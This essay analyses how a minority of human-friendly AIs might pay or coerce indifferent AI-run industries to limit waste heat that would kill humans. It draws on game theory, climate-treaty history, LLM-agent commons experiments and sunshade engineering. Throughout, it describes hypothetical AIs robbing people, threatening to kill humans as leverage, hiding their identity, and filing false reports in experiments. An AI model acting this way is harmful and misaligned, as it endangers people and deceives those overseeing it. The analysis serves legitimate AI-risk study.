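In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) uses simple game theory to ask when a very strong AI would choose not to rob people. The AI in his model doesn't care about human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. It buys the zinc if humans can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. Thompson notes that the same reasoning covers pollution, since a polluter in effect takes clean air or water from others without paying.

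He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. In one version, several such AIs control different territories, and an AI that takes too much drives people and their zinc production into a rival's territory. In another, a single AI rules everyone. It can take everything now, which ruins future production, or it can tax people moderately forever. Let *S* be what it gets in a year of taking everything, *s* what it gets in each year after that, and *T* the yearly tax. If the AI values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's, then it prefers to tax when

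*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Suppose it could either take 10 units in the first year and 1 unit in each later year, or tax 4 units every year. It would choose the tax if *δ* were at least two-thirds.

Thompson expects an AI to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. This seems too optimistic for a fast-growing economy. If invested goods double in a year, an AI that seizes 10 units today can have 20 next year, so even an immortal AI should value a unit of income next year at half a unit today. With the numbers above, it would take everything unless human output was also growing quickly.

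These models also fit a shared atmosphere badly. People can't escape global warming by moving to another AI's territory. A single ruler would bear the whole loss if its pollution ruined human production, and Thompson suggests that it would therefore choose a sustainable level of pollution. But if a hundred equal companies shared the income from that production, each would keep all the profit from its own furnaces and bear only 1% of the loss from its pollution.

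In his last model, which is more useful here, the AI has just one chance to rob people, and they respond by producing only what they need to live on. An AI cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so a patient one does better to pay in advance for future goods. The friendly minority could apply this by paying polluters in instalments out of its future production. A polluter that attacked it would then destroy most of the payment it was due.

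### How competition raises the price

Suppose all companies double in size every year, and one stops growing for a month. It ends up 5.6% smaller relative to its rivals than it would otherwise have been (2^(−1/12) ≈ 94.4%), and if everyone then grows at the same rate, it never catches up. If the companies double every month, the pause halves its relative size. Even the 5.6% loss is more than 50 million times the billionth that the AIs would lose as a group.

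The loss is smaller when more companies pause together. If companies that make up half of the industry pause for a month, their combined share falls from 50% to 48.6%, so they lose 2.9% of what they had. The loss is 0.6% if they make up 90% of the industry and 0.06% if they make up 99%. If every company pauses, none loses share, and only the small collective loss remains.

The minority can afford far more if the companies pause together than if each pauses alone. Suppose it controls a tenth of the industry and compensates all the others as if each were pausing alone. A single month would cost it 5.6% of the other nine-tenths of the industry, which is half of everything it owns, and a second month would take nearly all the rest. But if each company promises to pause only if the others do, the minority only has to compensate them for the delay, which is cheap for any AI that isn't in a great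 hurry.

Since the minority can't buy restraint from polluters one at a time, it has to organize a deal in which most of them restrain one another, and use its money to make joining more attractive than staying out.

### The terms of a deal

The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1960 why such a deal is possible even if the polluters have the right to pollute. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 worth. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he keeps the steer only if it earns him more than $3. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give it up, so he still keeps it only if it earns him more than that. The herd is therefore the same size under either rule, although the rule determines who pays.

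Paying polluters to hold back is an application of the Coase theorem, which assumes that rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing. Coase stressed that bargaining is usually costly. With thousands of companies sharing one atmosphere, this cost is likely to be the main obstacle, so a workable deal needs terms that are easy to state and check.

A payment scheme would start with a cap on the heat from all industry on Earth, such as the 1.2 PW of the 1% line. The cap should apply to energy use rather than temperature, because temperature lags behind. Long-lived gases would need their own limits.

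The companies would then divide the 1.2 PW. Shares proportional to current size are probably the easiest to agree on, and if companies can trade them, those that find it hardest to leave Earth can buy from the rest. A minority that owns a tenth of the industry could also move its factories into space first and give its room under the cap to the others. They would get 11% more room, enough for almost two months of growth if they double in size every year.

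After that, the industry would have to grow somewhere else. Polluters can't keep doubling on Earth for long. About seven doublings after the 1% line, waste heat would exceed all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Even the bare energy-balance formula gives an average temperature over 70 °C by then, and machines need cooling too. The minority is asking polluters to move a few doublings earlier than they would otherwise have to.

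The cap leaves enough energy for the move. Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. Suppose launches use a tenth of the energy under the cap, and a tenth of that ends up as motion. Industry could still launch about 6 billion tonnes a year, around three times the weight of steel the world now makes annually. If all of it were solar panels that weighed a kilogram per square metre and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, one year's launches would supply 1.6 PW, more than all industry on Earth could use under the cap. Factories on the Moon could launch the same weight with about 1/22 of the energy and would add no heat to Earth.

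The delay depends on how much less the industry can build in space for the same effort. Let *e* be the new capacity it gets in space for the effort that would have built one unit on Earth. If growth is equally fast in both places, an industry that moves ends up log₂(1/*e*) doublings behind one that could stay on Earth forever. With one-year doublings, the delay is a month if *e* is 94%, a year if it is half and over three years if it is a tenth. But a polluter that stays also has to move eventually and faces the same penalty then, so in the long run the early movers are behind only to the extent that launches get cheaper in the meantime. Christiano's and Greenblatt's month may therefore be less of an underestimate than it looks from these figures.

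Companies that move early fall behind those that have not yet moved, and the minority would be paying to make up for this. If building in space took 6% more effort, a minority with a tenth of the industry would need a little over half of its own growth to cover the difference for everyone else. If it took twice the effort, the minority would need nine times its entire growth. The companies would then have to bear most of the extra effort themselves, which they can do without falling behind only if they all move at about the same time.

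The minority could instead promise some of its future resources in space. If a minority with a tenth of the power on Earth eventually gets a tenth of the stars, it could give away a billionth of all the stars by giving up only a hundred-millionth of its share. That would be a good deal for patient AIs that trusted the promise, but worth little to a company that might go out of business next year.

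A promise to limit heat looks easier to check than most. A company that secretly gave off 12 TW, 1% of the cap, at 1,000 watts per square metre would need plants covering an area the size of Qatar, and these would glow in satellite infrared images. To hide the heat in the sea, it would have to warm about 3 million cubic metres of water by one degree every second, around fourteen times the flow of the Amazon. Measuring Earth's overall energy balance would not be enough to catch the company, because scientists can determine that balance only to within about 0.1 watts per square metre at best, or 50 TW over the whole planet. Inspectors would have to look for individual plants, and many small ones would be harder to find.

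Finally, the minority should pay in small, frequent amounts. Suppose restraint costs a polluter *c* per period and earns it a payment *p*. By keeping the deal, the polluter earns *p* − *c* in every period, which is worth (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *δ*) to it today. If it takes one payment and cheats, it gets *p* once and nothing afterwards. So it keeps the deal as long as

*p* ≥ *c*/*δ*

A company that can double its money in a year has a discount factor *δ* of one half for yearly payments, so the minority would have to pay it twice what restraint costs. With monthly payments, *δ* is 0.944, and the minority would have to pay only 6% more than restraint costs. Both figures assume that inspectors discover cheating within one payment period. The minority has little reason to stop paying, because the factories on Earth would start growing again as soon as it did.

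### Sellers who pollute in order to be paid

Governments have tried paying polluters, with mixed results. One of the worst cases involved HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant. A tonne of it warms the climate more than 10,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas, then sell those credits to polluters in rich countries that had to meet emission limits.

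Michael Wara, a legal scholar at Stanford, calculated in 2007 that the credits expected by 2012 for destroying HFC-23 would cost buyers about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would have cost less than €100 million. Some manufacturers could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant they made. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found that plants in Russia earning credits under a related scheme had raised their output of waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could get credits for destroying more of them. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

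The buyers made two mistakes. They paid according to the value of the carbon saved, when a small premium over the factories' costs would have been enough, and in Russia they let the seller influence how much gas there was to destroy. A friendly minority that paid a fixed price for every terawatt switched off would repeat both mistakes. A company could build a terawatt of plain electric heaters and collect money for leaving them off.

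A cap with fixed shares avoids this, because the minority then pays companies to stay within their shares, not to close whatever they have built. But companies that expect such a deal will expand beforehand to get a larger share, and a company that builds heaters only to be paid for not using them is making a threat. The negotiators could base the shares on each company's size at some date before anyone proposed the deal. But if the industry doubles every year, even a baseline from one year ago would give the average company a share based on half its present size, and companies founded since then would get nothing. Some companies would probably refuse.

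### Buyers who wait for others

Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground failed because almost nobody paid. In 2007 its president, Rafael Correa, proposed not to drill in part of Yasuní National Park, a stretch of Amazon rainforest with about 850 million barrels of oil under it. In return, he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. By 2013 the fund for the project had received about $13 million, less than half a percent of the target. Correa withdrew the offer, and drilling began in 2016.

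Anyone who valued the forest or the climate would have benefited from the deal whether or not they contributed, so it made sense to let others pay. Members of a friendly minority face the same temptation. If ten AIs want humans to survive, each would like the other nine to pay the polluters so that it can keep its resources for growth. An AI that cares more about humans than about its own position should resist this temptation better than governments did, but AIs that care only slightly may behave as governments did.

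The economist Bård Harstad showed in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (2016) that even a single buyer may wait too long. Suppose a landowner wants to cut down a forest and a buyer would gain more from keeping it. If the landowner expects the buyer to pay soon, he leaves the trees standing. But while they stand, the buyer gets what she wants for free and has no reason to pay. If she never pays, he cuts them down. Neither can settle on one course of action, so the buyer keeps putting off the purchase, and the landowner may cut down the forest before she makes it. A similar problem arises if she rents the forest instead of buying it.

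Ecuador is a fairly good example of this. In 2023 about 59% of its voters chose to stop drilling in that part of the park, without any payment from abroad. Governments that had refused to contribute got much of what they wanted, but only after seven years of drilling.

Polluters in a race are less likely to wait like Harstad's landowner, because they fall further behind with every month of restraint. A friendly minority could not reasonably hope to get that restraint for free, so it would have one less reason to delay buying it. Its members would still be tempted to let other buyers pay, but they could reduce this temptation by making pledges that become binding only once the total reaches the price, so that no one risks paying for a deal that fails.

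### Companies that refuse to sell

A deal can also push business toward those who stay out of it. When some countries burn less coal, its price falls and other countries burn more. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), Harstad proposed that countries that care about the climate buy foreign coal deposits and leave them unused, starting with the least profitable. If coal sells for $60 a tonne and a deposit costs $58 a tonne to mine, its owner makes only $2 a tonne and should accept slightly more than that to leave it alone. Once these deposits are off the market, price changes have little effect on how much coal is mined, so the buyers can cut their own use without others making up for it.

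This works because nobody can make a new coal deposit. Buying factories to close them wouldn't help the minority, because the seller could use the money to build another. The minority would have to buy something scarce that growth on Earth depends on, such as suitable land or certain ores. Fuel may not be scarce enough, because if the polluters have fusion power, the deuterium in seawater would last them around 400 million years at the 1% line.

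A company's temptation to hold out depends heavily on what the others agree to do. If they stop growing, even a small holdout that keeps doubling soon outgrows all of them combined, so the reward for refusing is enormous. If they instead move into space and grow as fast there, the holdout saves only the extra cost of moving, and it soon runs into Earth's limits while they do not. An agreement to move should therefore be much easier to maintain than an agreement to stop growing.

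Some companies might still hold out for a better offer, and even a small one would be in a strong position. At the 1% line, a minority with a tenth of the industry has 120 TW, and a holdout with 1% has 12 TW. The minority could offer the holdout 24 TW of capacity in space, which is twice the holdout's present capacity and a fifth of the minority's. But if the other polluters were all that size, there would be 90 of them, and giving each 24 TW would take 18 times the minority's capacity.

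The minority could promise at the start that if it offers a late joiner better terms, everyone who has already signed will get them too. Holding out would then be pointless, because the minority could not afford to pay everyone more. But this promise is weak because the minority wants humans to survive more than it wants to keep its word. A holdout that understands this may wait until Earth is close to the limit and then demand more.

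## Forcing polluters to hold back

A holdout can keep raising its price as long as the friendly minority can stop it only by paying. The alternative is coercion, which means making the polluter lose more from polluting than it gains. The minority has to detect the pollution, identify who is causing it, threaten a penalty, impose the penalty if the threat fails, and lift it once the polluter complies. Mistakes in the other steps can make the penalty useless, for example if the minority can't identify the polluter, or if the polluter expects to be punished whether or not it complies.

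### Why stopping a polluter is harder than deterring one

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from doing something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make an opponent act or stop what it is already doing. A country can deter an invasion by mining its border, announcing the mines and waiting. To compel an invader to leave, the country usually has to start hurting it and continue until it leaves.

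Compelling an opponent to stop something is usually harder than deterring it from starting. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a demand to stop needs a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can keep promising to comply later. Giving in to a demand is also more visible than being deterred, since a country that never invades can claim it never meant to. A country that retreats under threat looks weak and may expect further demands.

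The friendly minority faces a harder task if it waits until Earth is in danger, because the polluters will then have to close plants or abandon expansion already under way. It can make the task easier by announcing the cap early, along with the penalty for any plant built beyond it. Nobody then has to close anything to comply during the six or so doublings before industry reaches the 1% line. But the polluters have to believe that the minority will still be strong enough to punish them six doublings later.

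They also have to believe that it will leave them alone if they obey. Suppose that complying costs a polluter *c* and punishment costs it *L*. Let *p* be the chance of punishment if it refuses, and *r* the chance of punishment if it complies, either by mistake or because the minority has raised its demands. The polluter gains from complying only if

(*p* − *r*)*L* > *c*

Suppose punishment would destroy 20% of a polluter's plants and follows refusal half of the time. The polluter then expects to lose 10% by refusing, so it should accept restraint if that means losing only 6%. But if it also faced a 30% chance of punishment after complying, it would expect to lose 12% in total by complying, and it should refuse. False accusations therefore weaken a threat as much as missed violations do. By the same formula, penalties that the minority can lift, such as a trade ban or a deposit it can return,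 work better than bombing a factory, which it can't undo.

Any single penalty is a weaker deterrent when a polluter grows fast. If a polluter that doubles every year loses half of its plants, it is back to its old size a year later. The certainty of that loss could persuade it to pause for up to a year, but not to stop growing permanently. After ten more years of growth, it would be 512 times its present size even with the loss. To stop it permanently, the minority would have to threaten to destroy it completely or to strike again every year. As with payments, it is much more realistic to demand that polluters move their growth into space.

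### The Montreal Protocol and the hidden CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries stopped making chemicals that destroy ozone, is the best real example of coercion over a shared atmosphere. From 1990, its members banned imports of these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they banned exports to those countries. They later stopped importing products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A country that hadn't joined could escape the bans by showing that it kept to the treaty's limits.

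The members also considered banning goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They dropped the idea as impractical because customs officers had no good way to identify such goods.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade measures much of the credit, because a country outside the treaty would have lost suppliers and customers. Their effect is hard to measure, since a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. Chemical companies had also found substitutes, and a fund paid developing countries for the cost of switching to them. The minority would probably need a similar combination of payments and penalties.

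The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that since 2012 its concentration in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, an increase of a quarter. The measurements were sensitive enough to reveal this even though each year's extra emissions equalled only about 0.2% of the CFC-11 already in the air.

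The measurements pointed to eastern Asia but not to a particular country. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used the gas. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level.

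Scientists never traced the rest of the increase with confidence, because the stations could not detect emissions from large parts of the world. Much of the illegal gas is still in building foam and will leak out over decades.

This was a success by the standards of international politics, but the increase lasted about seven years. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 128-fold in that time. Waste heat should be faster to trace, since large plants show up in infrared satellite images. But the images don't show who owns a plant, and an AI could hide behind many subsidiaries or copies of itself. The minority might do better to cut off or disable the plant without first finding out who controls it.

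The CFC-11 case also depended on a government that could send police into the factories. The other countries only had to persuade China to enforce rules it had already accepted. Nobody has that authority over the firms in Critch's production web, so the friendly minority would have to enforce limits itself or form an alliance that could.

### A club with a tariff

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed such an alliance for carbon dioxide. Its members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. The tariff would cover even goods whose production emits little carbon, because its purpose is to make staying out expensive.

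Nordhaus modeled 15 regions, each of which joined a climate club only if it gained from joining. He tried carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per tonne and tariffs on nonmembers from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, essentially no regions joined. At $25 per tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all of them. At $100 per tonne, even a 10% tariff left much of the world outside. So mild penalties can support an agreement that costs members little, but not one that costs them a lot.

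The size of the club matters as much as the tariff rate. Suppose polluters sell to each firm in proportion to that firm's size. A 10% tariff then takes at most 1% of a polluter's revenue if the club makes up a tenth of the economy, and at most 9% if it makes up nine tenths. The minority could therefore begin by paying some polluters to join, and use trade penalties on the others once the club was large enough for exclusion to cost them substantial revenue.

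This plan has to succeed before the holdouts can supply one another with everything they need, since a tariff costs a company nothing if it doesn't sell to the club. Nordhaus also assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate with their own tariffs. The friendly minority can't assume that, and it could face much worse retaliation than tariffs.

### Threats against humans

A polluter under threat can respond by threatening to kill the people the minority wants to save, without having to defeat the minority itself. A long-lived poison or a quick increase in heat would be enough. Christiano counts human fragility among the weak points of his strategy-stealing assumption for much the same reason. The minority has no comparable target to threaten, because an AI can keep copies of itself in many places and rebuild its factories, while people can't be restored from a backup and all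 need the same air.

A polluter that killed everyone would lose its leverage, because the minority would have nothing left to protect and could put all its resources into fighting. If the polluter expected such a war, it would have a good reason not to kill, but it might doubt that the minority would still fight once fighting could no longer save anyone. The minority could make the threat more believable by building weapons that retaliate automatically, but these would also make an accidental war more likely. The threat of automatic retaliation still might not deter a polluter from killing the inhabitants of one small town and threatening a larger one.

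If one polluter wins an exemption from the cap by threatening a city, the others learn that threats work. A policy of never giving in would remove the incentive to make threats, but it would be as hard to believe as a promise never to pay holdouts more.

John Clark Levin, who writes about AI, objects that people would resist desperately if they saw that industry was about to boil the oceans and kill them. Either they would defeat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore thinks it unlikely that an AI would kill billions of people as a side effect and leave the rest alive. He compares this to a pandemic, in which hospitals keep deaths low until they are overwhelmed, after which deaths rise suddenly.

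Levin is probably right that people would fight if they understood the danger in time, and a minority of friendly AIs would make their resistance more effective. But people would have to start early. Even if they kept control of all 20 TW of today's industry, they would control less than 2% of energy use by the time the total reached the 1% line. In Critch's story, people are also comfortable for most of this period and can't agree on whom to blame.

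His second possibility is more worrying for the minority. Human attacks could give an indifferent polluter its first reason to kill people. They could also spoil a deal, because if angry humans bombed a polluter after it had agreed to the minority's terms, they would be punishing it for complying. The minority would need enough influence over its human allies to make them stop attacking when it did.

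### War can breach the limits too

If threats fail, the minority may have to fight, and fighting could do the damage it wants to prevent. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2022 how many people would starve after a nuclear war because soot from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. In their smallest scenario, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, which put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The attacks would kill about 27 million people, and another 255 million would have no food by the end of the second year. A war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of soot would kill 360 million people in the attacks and more than 5 billion through famine.

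These estimates assume that countries stop trading food, and researchers dispute the amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional nuclear war and found that far less soot rose high enough to stay in the air for years. If they are right, famine would kill many fewer people.

The soot matters far more than the energy of the weapons. The 4,400 weapons in the scenario for the United States and Russia have a combined yield of 440 million tonnes of TNT, which is as much energy as industry at the 1% line gives off in 26 minutes. An economy of that size could build far larger arsenals than today's. But the combatants might also fight in ways that produce little smoke, such as sabotaging control systems or attacking industrial plants in deserts. The danger to people would depend mostly on what burned and which stored chemicals escaped.

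War is a poor threat for a friendly minority. If the polluters know that a war would probably kill most people, they will doubt that AIs devoted to human survival would start one. Smaller threats, such as disabling one plant for each plant built over the cap, are easier to believe, and carrying them out leaves a chance to stop the conflict before it destroys cities.

### Whether AI agents restrain one another

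All of this assumes that AIs would be willing to punish each other and respond sensibly to punishment. Researchers can't test this on the AIs of a future industrial economy, but they have had language models play small games about shared resources.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models in GovSim, an early and influential simulation. In its pollution scenario, five agents own factories beside a river, and each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1% of the water. The amount of clean water doubles every month, up to its original level, but the river never recovers if too little remains. The agents choose their output in private, see what the others chose and then talk. Across this and two similar scenarios, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in 53% of runs, and most models never did.

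The agents in GovSim could complain about a polluter but had no formal way to punish one. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to care only about its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. That is encouraging, but persuasion would probably work less well on a polluter that gained a lasting advantage from refusing.

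In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish each other. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. An agent could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. In the group with sanctions, it could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

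Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed only 5.4 and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions. Even the cooperative models hardly ever punished. People used 1.66 punishments for each reward, while the models' ratios ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for one version of o3-mini. The cooperative models got good results by rewarding each other, which is closer to the payment schemes of the previous section than to coercion.

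Some models punish the wrong agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a 2026 paper, tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that agents who contributed more received more punishment. The option to punish lowered cooperation, whereas it had raised cooperation considerably in experiments with people. Models this small are weak by current standards, so these results may be poor evidence of how the best ones behave.

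Dishonest agents can also turn enforcement against their honest rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) put equal numbers of well-behaved and misbehaving agents into three simulated markets. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and the reported agent was immediately removed. In two of the markets, the bad agents filed so many false reports that good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. Some of these bad agents had been trained only on harmful advice and insecure code, without being taught to abuse the reports.

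The third market was a shared fishery, where the same trained agents mostly told the truth, presumably because they lost fish themselves when others took too many. Polluters' honesty may therefore depend on whether the damage hurts them too. Machines can tolerate a climate that kills people, so at the limits the minority wants to defend, many polluters would have little reason to report real violations and good reason to accuse a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt got better results by tracking how reliable each agent's reports had been and penalizing repeated false ones more heavily. Their best system was as successful against bad agents as the simple one but removed half as many good agents.

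Agents also seem reluctant to take on enforcement when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, a 2026 study of how groups of agents design constitutions, the agents never proposed in 30 separate runs that members should give up their own resources to punish each other. They did propose penalties, but left them to an overseer or to the simulation itself. A friendly minority can't hand off penalties this way if there is no overseer above the AIs.

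*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), a successor to GovSim, tests what happens when agents have to act against a particular member. Five agents wrote laws as computer code, voted on them and lived under them. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which the community lasted without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the gain was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the lake could feed only four agents, the share rose from 0% to 2.5%.

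The agents often proposed laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, and 1.6% of those laws passed. Rehm then put versions of one law to repeated votes. It passed 8% of the time if it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would come only in a later crisis. This fits the case for setting penalties early, because agents may accept a rule against future polluters more readily than action against a current one. The comparison isn't exact, since agents were often expelled because resources were scarce, not because they had done something wrong.

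Extra resources also helped. When Rehm gave the community a stocked treasury, 27.5% of runs lasted without starvation, and nearly all of these kept all five members. Letting a single agent pass laws without a vote was less useful in this game, with 15% of runs lasting without starvation.

One strong agent can ruin a shared resource that equally powerful agents would have preserved. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four agents draw on a shared fund for 12 rounds. In some games, one of them was a king, who chose last and could take everything that was left. Across 11 models, the fund survived 73% less often with a king than among equals, and 87% less often if the king could also lie about how much was in it. Kings played by GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash held back enough for the fund to survive in every run of the version without lying. The weaker agents couldn't punish the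 king or form a coalition, so the game doesn't show whether either would have stopped the king.

Threats may also fail because agents don't always respond to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents contribute to a fund over ten rounds. If the fund fell short of its target, a disaster could destroy everyone's savings, with a probability that ranged from zero to certainty across the experiments. Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four still contributed when there was no risk. Several could correctly say which choice paid better, but this hardly changed what they did.

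That kind of habit would be good for humans if it was restraint. But an agent that ignores the stakes might also ignore penalties, so threats might be useless against a polluter whose habit was growth. Huynh and colleagues' game had no penalties, so this is an extrapolation. The game did show that a bare majority leaves little margin for error. In groups that aimed to meet the target exactly, one agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make everyone fail.

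*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. All six recent models it tested acted selfishly in one-off games. They cooperated much more when they could sign contracts with payments that depended on each player's actions, or hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knew. Repeated play encouraged cooperation less when partners kept changing. Cooperation under these arrangements increased in simulated populations where strategies with higher payoffs spread. Self-interested AIs might therefore keep to binding agreements, provided that somebody can enforce them.

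That condition is the main thing these games leave out. Their software collects every payment and carries out every expulsion, and no agent can attack the mediator. The agents also can't reinvest what they gain from cheating, so a cheater doesn't become twice as strong every year. Most games have fewer than ten players, often copies of the same model, and last 10 to 15 rounds. Agents punish each other at a fixed rate, such as spending one token to destroy three, while the resources needed to stop a real defended factory are unknown. None of the games has anything like a human population that one side can threaten and the other must protect. The experiments give some idea of how present models behave, but they can't show whether a minority of much more capable AIs could control the rest.

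### Signs that coercion is failing

The minority should track how long it takes to find a violation and impose a penalty. If this takes longer than one doubling time, a polluter that loses half its plants as a penalty will still be at least as large as when the violation began. A rise in the holdouts' share of energy use is an equally bad sign, even if the minority is winning every dispute, because it means penalties aren't slowing the holdouts enough.

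Trade can give an earlier warning. When holdouts buy less and less from the club, they may be learning to do without it, in which case a trade ban will soon have no effect. When a known violation goes unpunished, every polluter can see it and will lower its estimate of *p*. If inspectors receive many accusations they can't confirm, companies may be using the system against competitors.

Inspection and weapons would also slow the minority's growth. Suppose the polluters double in power every year, and the minority would too if it didn't divert a fifth of its growth to enforcement. It then grows by 80% a year, and its power relative to the polluters' falls by 10% a year. If it started with a tenth of total power, it would have about 6% after five years. As its share shrank, its threats would become less believable, even if it had carried out every earlier one.

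The most dangerous sign would be that a polluter is preparing to attack people, for instance by stockpiling a long-lived poison it has no industrial use for. Further pressure might then provoke an attack that kills the people it was meant to protect. The minority would have to be ready to back down on that polluter's emissions and deal with the damage another way. It can do this only if it has begun to build the means well before the limit is reached.

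## Offsetting the damage with shade and air repair

The friendly minority could also offset the polluters' effects instead of stopping them. If factories add 1.2 PW of heat, blocking 1.2 PW of sunlight that Earth would otherwise absorb keeps its average temperature about the same. This works even if the polluters agree to nothing and can't be deterred.

### Grams of shade per kilowatt

Each square metre of shadow stops Earth absorbing about 950 watts, which is 70% of full sunlight. Cancelling waste heat at the 1% line takes about 1.3 million square kilometres of shadow, roughly the area of Peru. At 10% it takes about 13 million square kilometres, a tenth of Earth's disc.

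Designers usually put the shade near L1, a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth where an object keeps pace with the planet and stays between it and the Sun. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, part of the shadow misses. Angel (2006), in *Feasibility of cooling the Earth with a cloud of small spacecraft*, calculated that 68% of it lands on Earth from 1.5 million kilometres away, but only 25% from 3 million. To dim sunlight by a fraction *δ*, the shade has to cover that fraction of the Sun's face as seen from Earth, so its area is

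*A* = *δ* × π*R*² × (*r*/*D*)²

Here *R* is the Sun's radius, *r* the distance from Earth to the shade and *D* the distance from Earth to the Sun.

Sunlight also pushes on the shade, so the shade must have a minimum weight to stay in place. Near L1, there is little net gravity toward the Sun to counter the push, so the shade has to be heavy. Closer to the Sun, the Sun's pull is stronger, but the shade has to be larger. Fuglesang and García de Herreros Miciano (2021), in *Realistic sunshade system at L1 for global temperature control*, put the lightest arrangement at 2.36 million kilometres from Earth, where dimming the Sun by 1% takes 3.79 million square kilometres of shade.

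The material matters too, because sunlight pushes a mirror about six times as hard as an ideal black sheet that sheds its heat from the back. *Deflective Sunshades* (Marazzato, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum mass for both. Angel's design, which weighs about 4 grams per square metre, uses a transparent film that bends the light only slightly, so the push is weaker still. The last column shows each published mass divided by the heat that the shade would cancel.

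| Design | Dimming | Mass (million tonnes) | Grams per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angel, transparent film | 1.8% | 20 | 9 |
| Marazzato and colleagues, ideal black disc | 1.7% | 48 | 23 |
| Fuglesang and García de Herreros Miciano, swarm of solar sails | 1% | 34 to 83 | 28 to 69 |
| Marazzato and colleagues, perfect mirror | 1.7% | 280 | 136 |

*A Zero-Radiation Pressure Sunshade for Supporting Climate Change Mitigation* (Borgue and Hein, 2021) proposed a lighter design of only 620,000 tonnes, but Marazzato and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how to make its finely structured film in such quantities. They would instead use ordinary aluminium, tilted so that sunlight glances off and just misses Earth. A tilt of 0.09 degrees would be enough and would nearly eliminate the push from sunlight. But at that angle the sheet would need over 600 times the area of its shadow, and no real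 metal reflects perfectly, so a practical version would be steeper and heavier.

The machinery that makes the heat weighs far more than any of these shades. A gas-fired power plant contains very roughly 2 kilograms of steel for each kilowatt of heat it gives off, and a nuclear plant more than 10, not counting the factories that use the electricity. Angel's shade would weigh about 1/200 as much as the gas plants whose heat it cancelled.

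Comparing costs leads to a similar conclusion if launches are cheap. Fuglesang and García de Herreros Miciano estimate that 1% dimming would cost $5 to 10 trillion, or $4 to 8 per kilowatt. A cheap gas-fired plant costs around $600 per kilowatt of heat. Shading therefore costs about a hundredth as much as the heating it offsets, so a minority with a tenth of total power can afford it. But the estimate assumes launches at $50 a kilogram. At $1,500, a low price today, launching the heavier version of the shade would cost around $100 per kilowatt, which the same minority could not afford.

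### Keeping up with the factories

The shade also has to grow as fast as the heat. SRM360, an organization that provides information about reflecting sunlight, notes that people have launched only a few tens of thousands of tonnes since the space age began. The mass launched each year has recently grown by around 43% annually, so it doubles in just under two years. If heat doubled every year, a launch industry growing at that rate would fall further behind each year.

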